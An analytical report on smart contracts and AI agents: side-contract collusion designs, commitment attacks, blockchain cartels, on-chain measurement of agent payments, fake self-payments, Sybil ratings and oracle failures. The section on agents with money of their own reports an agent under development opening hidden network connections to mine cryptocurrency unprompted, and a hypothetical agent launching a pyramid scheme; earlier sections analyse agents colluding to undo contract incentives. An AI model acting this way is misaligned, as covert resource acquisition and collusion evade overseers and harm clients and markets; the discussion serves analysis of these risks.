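People and simple trading programs were enough to cause both crashes, without advanced AI. To predict a cascade, an observer would need to know the trigger price of every large loan against the same asset. Anyone can work out many of these from the public records of lending pools, but companies like Binance keep their customers' positions private. The observer would also need to know how much other traders would buy at each lower price. Even a complete list of current offers would not show this, because traders can withdraw them as soon as prices start to fall.

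## Can agents use other contracts to undo a contract's incentives?

Tacit collusion with punishment lasts only while each seller expects the others to respond to a price cut. Agents that use smart contracts can instead bind each other with a side contract, a second agreement among the same agents that changes their incentives under the first. In the earlier example, a bond of 60 was enough to make honest translation the more profitable choice. If another party to the deal secretly promises the seller 100 for bad work, that bond is too small, and the escrow contract has no record of the promise.

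### Three contracts for one computation

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) considers a client that cannot feasibly check a long computation. The client gives the same task to two cloud companies and accepts the result if their answers match. But both clouds could skip the work and send the same invented answer.

The researchers give general conditions, and these figures are one example that meets them. Each cloud puts down a deposit of 400 and earns a fee of 100, and honest computation costs it 60. A trusted third party can redo the task for 250.

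The Prisoner's contract, named after the prisoner's dilemma, pays both clouds their fees and returns their deposits if their answers match. If the answers differ, the third party redoes the task. A cloud that cheated loses its deposit of 400: 250 pays the third party, and 150 goes to the honest cloud as a bonus.

The clouds can respond with a secret side contract, the Colluder's contract. One cloud, the leader, proposes it and pays the other, the follower, a bribe of 20. Each cloud also deposits 600, which it forfeits to its partner if it alone fails to send the agreed wrong answer. Each pair of figures below lists the leader's gain first.

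| Leader sends | Follower sends | Prisoner's contract alone | With the Colluder's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct answer | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| Correct answer | Agreed wrong answer | 190, −400 | −430, 220 |
| Agreed wrong answer | Correct answer | −400, 190 | 200, −410 |
| Agreed wrong answer | Agreed wrong answer | 100, 100 | 80, 120 |

Under the Prisoner's contract alone, a cloud does better by sending the correct answer, whatever the other cloud sends. It earns 40 instead of losing 400 if the other cloud is honest, and 190 instead of 100 if the other cloud cheats. This works because the deposit is larger than 310, the cost of the computation plus the third party's bill.

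The Colluder's contract reverses the result. The follower now does better with the wrong answer in both cases. The leader can foresee this, so it sends the wrong answer too, earning 80 instead of losing 430. Both clouds earn more than the 40 they would earn honestly, and the client accepts a false result. The bribe has to be below 60, the cost the leader saves, and the deposits have to exceed 570.

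The Colluder's contract also requires a record of what each cloud sent. The Prisoner's contract provides one, because it stores the answers on the same blockchain. A contract that keeps clear public records for its own use can therefore make a side contract easier to enforce.

The client could respond with a larger reward for honesty, but the clouds could then raise their secret deposits. Dong and colleagues instead designed the Traitor's contract, which rewards the follower for reporting the plan:

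1. The leader signs the Colluder's contract and locks up its money.
2. Before signing, the follower reports the plan to the client. The two sign the Traitor's contract, in which the client deposits 650 and the follower 250.
3. The follower now signs the Colluder's contract and does the computation. It sends the correct answer under the Traitor's contract but the agreed wrong answer under the Prisoner's contract.
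4. The client calls the third party, which finds that both clouds cheated. Each loses its 400.
5. The Traitor's contract returns the follower's 250 and pays it the client's 650.

The follower has kept to the Colluder's contract, so it also gets its 600 back and keeps the bribe. It gains 210, compared with 120 for staying loyal. The leader loses 420. A leader that expects this never proposes the plan, and both clouds do the work for 40 each. Clouds have no incentive to file false reports either, because a cloud that reports an honest partner loses its 250.

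Dong and colleagues argue that a further counter-contract would be pointless, because once the third party steps in, each cloud's result depends only on whether it cheated. This argument seems incomplete, since the proof covers the three contracts as written but not every possible fourth contract. The Traitor's contract is also on the ledger, so the clouds could add a clause that gives the leader the follower's 600 if the leader shows that the follower signed it. Reporting would then cost the follower 390, even if it kept the bribe.

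It also assumes an honest client, an incorruptible third party, and a task with one fixed answer. The clouds are assumed to care only about money, think through every later move, and deal with each other only once. An AI agent that looked only one step ahead might still collude. Running each contract on Ethereum cost less than a dollar at 2017 prices, but the researchers acknowledge that the deposits would tie up a lot of cash for a cloud with many clients.

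### The advantage of committing first

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) studies side contracts more generally. It treats a smart contract as a way for a player to give up some of its future choices before a game begins, which can make an otherwise empty threat believable.

Suppose one player has a coin, and a second player can destroy them both if it doesn't get the coin. The owner would normally keep the coin, because nobody expects the second player to destroy itself over a coin. But if the second player can first deploy a contract that carries out the threat automatically, the owner is better off handing over the coin.

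In this model, being able to commit first never hurts a player, because the player can always deploy a contract that commits it to nothing. Committing first can also bring a large gain. Suppose a translation is worth 160 to the buyer and costs the seller 60. If the seller first commits to a price of 159, the buyer must choose between a gain of 1 and no deal. If the buyer first commits to paying at most 61, the seller faces the same choice.

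When both agents can deploy contracts, the first contract can also respond to the second. For example, the seller's contract might reject any buyer that has bound itself to pay less than 159.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach illustrate this advantage with an example and do not prove that the leader always takes most of the gain. A buyer with other sellers could leave. The advantage also depends on the commitment being binding. A contract that owns a token can block its sale for less than 159, but a translator can still sell its labour for less from another address.

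The outcome quickly becomes hard to predict as the number of contracts grows. The researchers give an efficient method for two contracts in a game where everyone sees every move. With an unlimited number of contracts, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists for large cases. A designer could use the two-contract method to analyse a simple escrow contract, but probably not a market in which every agent can write contracts.

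### Two similar escrow contracts

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, call a contract resilient if letting its parties deploy side contracts, in any order, does not change the outcome. They tested two published escrow designs with nearly the same purpose.

In one design, the seller of a digital file publishes its hash, and both sides put down a deposit. The buyer then accepts or rejects the file. A buyer that rejects a file matching the hash still pays the price and also loses its deposit. Suppose the file is worth 160 to the buyer, the price is 100 and the deposit is 20. A buyer that accepts gains 60.

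The seller can attack by deploying a side contract that sends the right file only if the buyer has bound itself to reject it. The buyer complies because it gains 40 from getting the file, even after losing its deposit, and would gain nothing by refusing. The seller earns the same as in an honest sale, so the result relies on the assumption that players choose the outcome that is worse for others when their own payoffs are equal. This limits its practical importance.

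The attack also works only if the buyer can bind itself. If only the seller can deploy a side contract, the buyer can accept the file once it arrives, and the threat fails. The design is therefore safe when only one party can commit, but not when both can.

The other design calls an oracle if the seller contests a rejection, and whoever loses the dispute loses money. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this design is resilient if the oracle is wrong less than half the time and the deposits are the right size.

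*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) proves that if a contract is resilient when a given number of parties can commit, it is also resilient when fewer can. Designers should therefore test a contract with every party able to commit.

Side contracts can also unite bidders against a seller. On many blockchains, users compete for limited space in the next block by offering tips to whoever assembles it. Suppose ten users each value a place at 10 dollars, but the block has only six places. Competition pushes the tips up to about 10 dollars, leaving the users with almost no gain. Landis and Schwartzbach describe an attack in which one user deploys a contract that secures its own place for almost nothing and makes the other nine enter a lottery for the remaining five. Each of the nine can expect to gain about 5.60 dollars, and the block's assembler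 loses nearly all its tips.

The threat that holds the group together is mostly a return to ordinary bidding. The attack works when the highest bidders don't value a place much more than the middle bidders do. The result is theoretical and doesn't describe an attack observed on a live blockchain.

### Cartels with deposits

Thibault Schrepel argues in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (2019) that smart contracts can stabilise cartels by recording what members do and punishing those that deviate. For example, the two translators who each charged 130 could each lock 300 in a contract that takes a seller's deposit after any recorded sale below 130. A seller that undercut the other would then lose more than the 250 it gained in the first week, so the arrangement would work even between sellers that cared nothing about later profits.

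A contract that commits algorithms to cooperating would remove one obstacle to collusion between them. Dorner draws on cooperative AI research that lists the difficulty of making such commitments as one of several barriers. The others include the difficulty of understanding another algorithm and communicating with it, and a contract makes both easier only if the agents can agree on its terms.

The cartel's contract, like any other, can detect only some of what its members do. A member can give a customer a private rebate, or sell from an address its partner doesn't know about. If the contract detects only one price cut in five, the deposit has to exceed 1,250 instead of 250.

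Lin William Cong and Zhiguo He (2019), in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts*, model how blockchains and smart contracts can increase either competition or collusion. An unknown seller can use a smart contract to make a believable promise about delivery, which helps it enter the market. But maintaining a shared record also spreads information about trade, which established sellers can use to watch each other and collude.

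There is little evidence so far of real cartels using smart contracts this way, though a successful one would try to stay hidden. A cartel contract would also give courts proof of an agreement, which tacit collusion lacks, because its code and the members' signed transactions would stay on the public ledger. Investigators would still have to link the addresses to companies and work out what the code was for. In Dong and colleagues' implementation, for example, the Colluder's contract stores the agreed answer in a cryptographic form that conceals it.

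In 2021, Dorner thought it was probably too early to change the law for self-learning algorithms that collude. He was more concerned about competitors using one central pricing algorithm, which he thought might already justify legislation. A contract that set prices for several sellers would be much closer to the second case.

Many competition authorities also have leniency rules, which offer immunity or a smaller fine to a cartel member that confesses. The Traitor's contract is a private version of such a rule. A cartel's deposit makes confession more expensive if the informer must stop charging the agreed price, so an authority might have the informer keep charging it while investigators gather evidence. Leniency is worth little to a member that doesn't expect to be identified.

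### Agents with money of their own

Marino and Juels worry more broadly about agents that nobody can identify or stop. They argue that access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates new routes to harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. The resulting harms could be harder to detect and reverse, and could spread into the physical world, since an agent with money can pay people to help it.

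In one of Marino and Juels's scenarios, a person tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and it launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Authorities might be unable to shut down the contract or find the person behind it. Marino and Juels also cite researchers at Alibaba who found that an agent under development had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

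One objection is that human criminals already use the same tools, so AI may only make an old problem larger. A few mishaps are also weak evidence of how often agents will cause serious harm. Agents often still depend on exchanges and stablecoin issuers, although Marino and Juels think an agent could learn to avoid the controls that these intermediaries impose.

Proposed remedies include testing agents' blockchain skills before release, adapting existing fraud detection, and adding kill switches to contracts that agents deploy. But a kill switch, like an upgrade key, also lets whoever holds it interrupt an honest deal.

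### What a designer can assume

A designer can rely on the contract to make the payments written into it and to stop the parties from spending locked assets elsewhere. But the parties may receive other payments as a result of the same deal. A clause forbidding side contracts would be hard to enforce because the contract cannot search for them.

The designer can at least estimate how much money it would take to undo the incentives. Dong and colleagues assume that no money comes from outside, but suppose a rival of the client wants both clouds to send the same wrong answer. The rival deploys a contract that pays a cloud 441 if it alone sends that answer, and pays each cloud 91 if both do. Each cloud then earns 1 more by cheating than by being honest, whether the other sends the right answer or the wrong one. Both therefore cheat, and the rival pays only 182, although the clouds' deposits total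 800. The rival never has to pay the 441, but offering it ensures that a cloud would earn more by cheating even if the other were honest.

Dong and colleagues suggest larger deposits as a defence against outside money. Raising each deposit to 1,000 would increase the rival's bill to 1,382. Whether that would deter the rival depends on how much a false result is worth to it, which the designer can only guess.

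Paying insiders to report a side contract is another defence, but it works only if the two parties have separate interests. If one principal secretly owns both clouds, it earns 80 when both are honest and 200 when both send the same invented answer. If one cloud reported the other, the two would together lose 210, so their owner would not let either report.

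## How much of an agent population can be read from a public ledger?

A client that suspects its two cloud companies have the same owner can look for evidence on the ledger, which shows where each address got its money, whom it pays and when. Analysts use these records to infer which addresses belong to the same owner, a method called entity resolution, and can do so for millions of addresses at once.

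Most of the evidence on AI agents comes from two sources: x402 payments on Base, a blockchain linked to Coinbase, and the ERC-8004 registries.

### Finding the payments

An analyst first has to find the agents' payments, but nothing on the ledger labels a payment as x402. A payment counts as x402 because of web messages that the buyer and seller exchange off the chain. Base records only a USDC transfer and an event that the token contract emits whenever someone pays by signed authorisation, whether or not the payment uses x402.

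*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of counting over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

| What the analyst counts on Base | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Every USDC transfer sent by an address that ever submitted a signed authorisation | not given | $42.3 billion |
| Every transfer by signed authorisation | 140.3 million | $772.1 million |
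| Only those submitted by one of 30 listed facilitators | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |

The first rule includes much activity unrelated to x402. The second and third give similar numbers of payments but very different values, because the 0.04 percent of signed transfers above $1,000 accounted for 89 percent of the money. The researchers used the third rule, which depends on the list of facilitators. Two independently kept lists agreed on 29 of the 30, but a facilitator absent from both would be missed.

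Published totals therefore vary a lot. Levine compares three figures for the same 30 days in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. Bloomberg reported $24 million, using data from the x402 website. Ledger data from the analytics company Allium gave about $3 million. An analyst at Artemis then removed wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles, which left $1.6 million. Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, an investment firm that would benefit from a larger market, so his preference for the smallest figure is somewhat more credible.

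### Working out which addresses go together

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the ten translation sellers have one owner. Three kinds of trace can help:

1. **Funding.** A new address has to get its first money somewhere. If one address sent exactly 50 dollars to each of the ten sellers, they may well be related.
2. **The payment graph.** This is a map in which addresses are points and transfers are arrows. If all ten sellers pass their income to one address, and that address also funds their buyers, the money is going in a circle.
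3. **Timing.** Sellers with a common owner may start on the same day or stop together.

An analyst who mistakenly links addresses with different owners makes the market look more concentrated than it is, while one who fails to link addresses with the same owner makes it look more competitive than it is.

Linking addresses by a shared funding source often produces false links. An exchange may pay thousands of customers' withdrawals from one address, and a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one account. An owner who wants to hide a link can fund each address through a different exchange, a few weeks apart.

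A false link can also affect other addresses, because an analyst who links address A to B and B to C puts all three in one cluster. A thousand addresses form 499,500 pairs, so a rule that wrongly joins one pair in 10,000 would create about 50 false links, enough to merge many unrelated groups.

Ling and colleagues guard against this by accepting a common funder as evidence only if nearly all the addresses it funds belong to one group that pays the same recipient. They never merge addresses through an exchange or a similar shared service. For example, three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 had received their first money from two exchanges, and the method did not group them with the exchanges' other customers. These restrictions also cause the method to miss more links.

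Nobody has a list of the true owners of x402 addresses, so nobody can measure how often either error occurs. The Ethereum auction study could at least check its test against 24 known pairs of builders.

Even a cautious method of grouping addresses by operator finds that three operators make more than half of the x402 payments on Base. If each address is counted as a separate payer, it takes the 112 busiest to account for more than half.

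### Where the money ends up

Researchers usually look for fake trading on exchanges by checking for round amounts, constant activity and machine-like regularity. Those signs are of little use among agents, since a genuine agent may well buy the same one-cent forecast every minute. Ling and colleagues instead check whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's own cluster, and sort the payments into three classes.

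| Class | Definition | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | The payer and recipient are the same address, or belong to a cluster that no money leaves | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | The payer and recipient are in the same cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer is in no known cluster | 15.0% | 29.1% |

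Fictitious payments make up about a fifth of payments by number but more than half by value, while most internal payments are tiny.

The largest internal cluster belongs to an operator listed as lnpay. One funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient. The recipient took in $415,765 and returned 98 percent to the funder. Because the other 2 percent left the cluster, the researchers classed the payments as internal rather than fictitious.

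A payment classed as internal may still be a real purchase between separate owners. A company that holds wallets for many customers, for example, could produce the same pattern as a single owner. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also describe 85 percent of payments as operators paying among their own addresses, which is more than the method can establish. If they stop counting clusters as internal when the only evidence is shared funding, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments falls from 85 to 72 percent.

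The same classes give a range for genuine trade between independent parties:

1. All x402 payments on Base in the period came to $44.1 million.
2. Without the fictitious payments, $20.3 million remains.
3. Without the internal payments as well, $12.8 million remains.
4. Of that, only $187,861 went to a service in the Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue of x402 sellers.

Ling and colleagues place the independent economy between the last figure and the second, which differ by more than a factor of a hundred. The upper limit is firmer than the lower. The lower limit could be too high, because the analyst may have missed a link between a buyer and a listed seller, or far too low, because the other $12.6 million may include payments to honest sellers who never joined the catalogue.

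Ling and colleagues tried to narrow the range by judging how the remaining payers behaved. Seven people labelled a sample of 500 payers, and models trained on the clear cases flagged 88 percent of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. This is weak evidence because the labels are opinions about what an agent ought to look like, and the researchers leave it out of their range for that reason.

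The catalogue's size is also misleading. Its 25,163 listings for Base led to just 811 recipient addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Two producers of near-identical listings accounted for 77 percent of the catalogue and had earned about $2,234 between them. The ledger alone does not show which sellers are still open. When the researchers sent one request to each of the 910 web hosts behind the listings, 52 percent replied with a live demand for payment.

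### Why anyone would pay themselves

Because facilitators pay the gas, an operator can make millions of payments to its own addresses and get nearly all its money back. Public indexes rank services by their number of payments, which gives operators a reason to do this. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments cost the facilitators about $356,000 in gas, or $143,000 by a second sampling method. The lnpay cluster made 31.6 million payments, and its funder got back all but $6,917.

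When the largest facilitator began charging a fee on 1 January 2026, daily payments dropped by about 684,000. The drop fits the explanation, but several large groups of wallets were shutting down at about the same time, and the researchers could not separate the two causes.

The number of payers also fell as the number of payments rose, whereas growth in real demand would normally bring in new buyers. In October 2025, 175,234 addresses made an average of 23 payments each. By January, 14,581 addresses were making an average of 832 each.

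Timing supports the same interpretation. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over the day, where 0 means an even rate around the clock. The median was 0.79 for payers of listed services outside any known operator's cluster, and 0.08 for payers in the fictitious class. Given one payer from each group, an analyst using this measure could identify which was which about 85 percent of the time. The daily pattern probably reflects human sleep, so an agent that works through the night on behalf of a real customer would be misclassified as fictitious.

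### How many of the payers are AI agents?

Independent trade is not the same as agent trade, because a person's script can buy from a stranger and an agent can pay its owner's other address. Hodge, writing for TRM Labs, tried to estimate the agents' share. He started with $52.7 million in x402 payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 and removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.6 million of likely commerce, to which he applied two tests.

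The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if a facilitator submitted its payments, the payments averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. Payers that passed this test accounted for 7.5 percent of the value, or about $1.9 million. The strict test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in an ERC-8004 registry or have bought from more than one seller. Payers that passed the strict test accounted for 0.6 percent, or about $154,000.

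Both tests rely on varied prices, on the assumption that an agent tries different services while a script repeats one purchase. Hodge concedes that this may miss agents with a single purpose. An agent that buys the same one-cent forecast every hour would fail even the permissive test. The strict test would also count a simple script as an agent if it bought differently priced items from two sellers for several months. The two percentages are therefore estimates that depend on how the tests define an agent, and the true share could lie outside the range between them.

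The screens applied before the tests have a similar problem. A rule that excludes sellers with fewer than ten buyers would keep a cluster like lnpay's, which has hundreds of paying wallets, but remove an honest new seller with nine customers.

TRM sells blockchain monitoring, which is a reason for caution about Hodge's conclusion that agent payments need more of it. It is less of a reason to doubt the numbers, because a company looking for new business is unlikely to want the market to seem this small.

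### Chainalysis's count

A report by Chainalysis, another company that sells blockchain analysis, is more optimistic. It counts more than 138 million x402 payments on Base since May 2025, over 87 percent of them between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, according to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*. The news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* adds that the count covers the 16 months to September 2026, and that it doesn't show how many users there were or how much they spent.

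This total is hard to reconcile with Ling and colleagues' count, which had reached 136.7 million by late June. At the average of about 145,500 payments a day that they recorded in the first half of 2026, July and August would have added about nine million more. Activity may have collapsed over the summer, but it is more likely that the two teams count differently.

As a sign of lasting use, Chainalysis also tracks whether wallets receive more money within 30 days of their first funding. Among wallets that made payments on at least two days, the share that did rose from 70.6 percent of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025 to 89.3 percent of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* reports that the median time between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late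 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Chainalysis takes this as a sign that people now set up wallets for particular tasks.

But an operator who sets up a few hundred wallets to pay himself will also fund them minutes before use and keep topping them up. In Ling and colleagues' data, only about 2 percent of payers in the fictitious and internal classes were active on just one day, compared with 73 percent of all payers. Repeated top-ups show that a wallet is part of an organised activity, which may or may not be trade.

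Payment records can understate how much a country uses AI agents. In the report's geographical figures, wallets linked to the United States made 88.1 percent of the payments Chainalysis could locate for running AI models, and Chinese wallets made 0.1 percent. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, suggests in iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) that Chinese developers often run open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. An agent that runs a model on its owner's computer makes no payment for it, so even heavy use would leave no trace on the ledger.

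### Counting registered agents

The ERC-8004 registries should make counting agents easier, because each entry is supposed to represent one. Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, along with the ratings clients had left.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No pointer to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
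| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of leaving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The third row amounts to about 12,000 agents, or 7 percent of all registrations. Xiong and colleagues sometimes call these agents' services live, but they checked only that the file declares a service, so fewer than 12,000 agents may actually work.

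The researchers based the Sybil figures on one signal, flagging reviewers whose first money came from the same ordinary address, either directly or through intermediate addresses. Two strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange could be flagged this way, so some flags may be false. The ratings themselves make widespread coordination more plausible. Groups of linked reviewers gave the same scores and tags to long lists of agents, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

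Coordinated ratings sometimes lowered agents' scores. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing those flagged as coordinated lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the flagged reviewers may have been running automatic checks rather than selling praise.

Ownership figures in the registries illustrate both kinds of error. On Base, one account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities at registration and then transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses, so counting only the first owners would greatly overstate its holdings. BNB Smart Chain has the most even ownership of the three, with the top 1 percent of wallets holding only 12 percent of agents, but two templates account for 85 percent of the agents there with a usable description. Those agents could belong to thousands of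 customers of the same popular tool or to a few principals with thousands of addresses, and the ownership records would look the same either way.

A rating would be more informative if an analyst could match it to a purchase, but at least 98.7 percent of ratings on each blockchain came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever sent USDC using the kind of signed authorisation that x402 uses, so most could not have paid for the service that way.

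### What the ledger leaves out

Even an analyst who knew exactly which addresses shared an owner could not tell from the ledger whether a person, a script or an agent had decided to make a payment, or which model an agent ran on. The ledger also omits side deals. A seller that charges 130 on the ledger may refund 30 by bank transfer, and a cartel can agree on its prices by email.

An escrow contract can make a deal harder to follow. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment, Xiong and colleagues traced 668 to the same address, an escrow contract shared by every job on one agent marketplace. The deposit into the contract includes no job number, and the contract later pays the seller at an address that doesn't match any payment address in the registry. They could therefore link a payment to a registered agent only when the buyer had paid directly and no other agent shared the wallet.

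Some blockchains also use cryptography to hide the sender, recipient and amount, so an outsider learns only that a valid transaction took place. A company that holds money for two agents can hide payments between them without cryptography, because it can update both balances in its own database and send nothing to a blockchain.

Owners can also spread their activity over several blockchains. Xiong and colleagues could match some owners across the three blockchains they studied because the same key produces the same address on each. Solana uses a different kind of address, so an analyst needs other evidence to connect an owner's accounts there with those on Base. Solana's version of USDC also lacks the event that marks a signed authorisation, so Ling and colleagues had to count every USDC transfer whose fee was paid by a listed facilitator, which gave 49.5 million payments. They treat that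 figure as an upper limit and do not add it to the total for Base.

Batching may come to hide more than any of these. A seller adds up many requests and settles the total in one payment. Coinbase has added this to x402, and Webeconomia's *Pagamenti agentici* (2026) reports that it allows prices below a hundredth of a cent. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, has a similar option. Dune's *Agentic payments*, the guide to a public dataset, explains that the buyer's money goes into escrow on the blockchain, the seller meters usage off-chain, and only the settlement appears in the data.

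Suppose an agent deposits $5, makes 340 requests at one cent each, and gets the rest back. The ledger records one deposit and one settlement of $3.40 instead of 340 payments, so the number of recorded payments can fall while real use grows. The ledger also omits the times of individual requests, which removes much of the evidence for telling machines from humans, who stop to sleep.

Batching can also hide a price rise. If an agent buys 130 searches at 1 cent each on Monday and 100 searches at 1.3 cents each on Tuesday, the ledger shows a $1.30 settlement for each day. All the sellers in a market could raise their prices by 30 percent in this way without changing any figure on the ledger. Only the buyers, the sellers and whoever runs the meter would have records of the individual prices.

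## Can oracles supply contracts with information about the whole market?

Most oracles report a price or settle one dispute, but an oracle could also report a property of a whole market to escrow contracts, such as how few owners control it. The contracts lack this information, but an analyst could get some of it by grouping the market's addresses by owner, even roughly.

For the ten translation sellers, the proposal has seven steps:

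1. The designers choose a measure and a limit, such as an HHI of 1,800.
2. The oracle's operators gather every sale they can find, from the ledger and from any private records that sellers hand over.
3. They group the sellers' addresses by owner, with all the errors that this involves.
4. They compute the index from the owners' shares of sales.
5. They attest to the result, either by signing it or by supplying a proof that they ran the agreed program.
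6. They publish the index in a contract, with a list of the addresses that belong together.
7. Marketplace contracts read the figures and act on them, for example by charging the largest owner a higher fee while the index is above the limit.

A mistake in one step carries into later steps, so seven valid signatures in step 5 do not correct a wrong grouping in step 3.

Defining what an oracle should measure across a market is already hard. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools built for agents, suggests tracking four things in agent payments: the agents' share of all transactions, their concentration in particular markets or periods, correlations between them, and early signs of stress. It adds that each sector needs its own model of when agent activity becomes dangerous. There is an accepted formula for concentration but not for collusion, and *Autonomous Agents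 on Blockchains* (2026) lists detecting tacit coordination among independent agents as an open problem.

### The parts that already exist

Price feeds already cover steps 4 to 6 for a single number. A proof-of-reserve feed does something similar for tokens that an issuer promises to back with an asset such as gold. The feed reports how much gold the issuer holds, and the token's contract can block the creation of more tokens than that gold would cover. But the feed doesn't report other claims on the gold, so an issuer that has also pledged it to a bank still looks fully backed, like the borrower whose 100 dollars satisfied ten lenders.

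Cryptographic proofs let a contract use past ledger data without trusting whoever supplies it. To prove that a seller charged 130 for a translation last night, someone submits the sale's log entry, a short list of intermediate hashes, and the header of the block containing the sale. The contract combines the entry with the hashes and checks that the result matches a summary in the header. It then hashes the header and compares the result with the block hash the blockchain has kept. If someone changed 130 to 100, the hashes would no longer match and the check would fail. Each header also contains the previous header's hash, so a longer proof can reach blocks whose hashes the contract can no longer look up.

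Proving that one sale took place doesn't prove that there were no others. A supplier could submit genuine records from five sellers and leave out the other five. To prevent this, the supplier can run a program over every block in a period and prove that the program added up all the sales from an agreed list of contracts. Contracts could then get exact market shares for every address on that list. The proof would still not show who owns the addresses, or include sales through contracts left off the list.

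### Aave's risk oracles

A risk oracle recommends a setting, such as the most that borrowers may take from a pool, and a contract applies it. The best-known examples served Aave, the large lending pool that sold collateral automatically in the crash of October 2025. Chaos Labs, the company that built them, says they helped Aave grow to more than 250 markets on 19 blockchains, with hundreds of updates a month. It also says that Aave had no material bad debt (loans that nobody will repay) in the more than three years it worked for Aave. Unlike a price feed, which any contract can read, a risk oracle has to suit the design of one lending system.

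One of these oracles failed on 10 March 2026. It managed a safeguard called CAPO, which limits how fast the accepted price of certain tokens can rise, so that nobody can inflate a token's price and borrow too much against it. The failure involved wstETH, a token that represents ether its holders have locked up to earn rewards. One wstETH was then worth about 1.228 ether, and it gains a little value each week.

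CAPO calculates its ceiling from a past exchange rate, the date of that rate, and the maximum growth rate it allows. The stored rate was more than a year old. The oracle tried to replace it with the rate from seven days earlier, but the contract limits increases to 3 percent every three days. The stored rate therefore rose only part of the way to the new value, even though its date was fully updated. According to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026), the resulting ceiling was about 1.1939, and Aave valued the token 2.85 percent too low.

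That was enough to hurt people who had borrowed close to their limit. Suppose a borrower has collateral worth 100, a loan of 93.50, and a limit of 95 percent of the collateral's value. When the contract values the collateral at 97.15, the limit falls to about 92.30, which is less than the loan, so the contract sells collateral. Aave's contracts sold 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26 million, from 34 accounts. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) puts the borrowers' losses at about $1.03 million, from 47 wrongful liquidations and more than four hours of depressed prices. Aave planned to compensate them with recovered money and its own treasury.

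Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* accepts responsibility but describes the error as a narrow edge case after about two years of CAPO working without a false positive. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) is more critical, pointing out that this was the first update from a newly deployed program and that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the error. LlamaRisk was Aave's other risk adviser and later took over the work, so it had a commercial interest in the criticism, but its point about testing seems right.

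LlamaRisk also complained that outsiders could see the updates but not audit the software that generated them. In February 2026, LlamaRisk had found a second oracle behaving differently from its published description. That oracle controlled how steeply interest rates rise when borrowers have taken nearly all of a pool's money. Under stress, it lowered the setting instead of raising it, and the setting stayed below its stated minimum for over 125 hours.

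Chaos Labs announced in April that it was leaving Aave, citing disagreements about risk management and a budget too small for the work. Aave Labs, which develops the system, replied that Chaos Labs had also asked to be the only risk provider. The oracles have published nothing since 8 April, and LlamaRisk said it would handle their functions manually. A loss of $1 million is small for a system that once held more than $26 billion. But an oracle for a whole market would supply data to many such systems, so one bad update could cause wrongful sales in all of them. They would also all lose the service if its operator left.

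### Circuit breakers and activity fees

Contracts can also limit sudden activity using only their own records. ERC-7265, an Ethereum standard proposed in 2023, describes a circuit breaker for tokens leaving a lending pool or similar system. If withdrawals within a set period exceed a limit, the contract rejects further withdrawals or holds the money for a cooling-off period. The designers studied normal use and found that sudden outflows above 25 percent are rare except during a hack, according to Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts*.

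With a limit of 25 percent, a thief could take at most $25 million from a $100 million pool before the breaker tripped. But each breaker counts only its own pool's withdrawals. If ten such pools each lost 20 percent of their deposits in the same hour, no breaker would trip, even though a fifth of the market's money would have left. An oracle that reported the total could trigger all ten. Chainlink's *What Are Risk Oracles?* describes a similar arrangement, in which a contract pauses withdrawals or trading when an oracle reports a drop in liquidity. Chainlink sells oracle services, so its description of the product isn't evidence that the method works.

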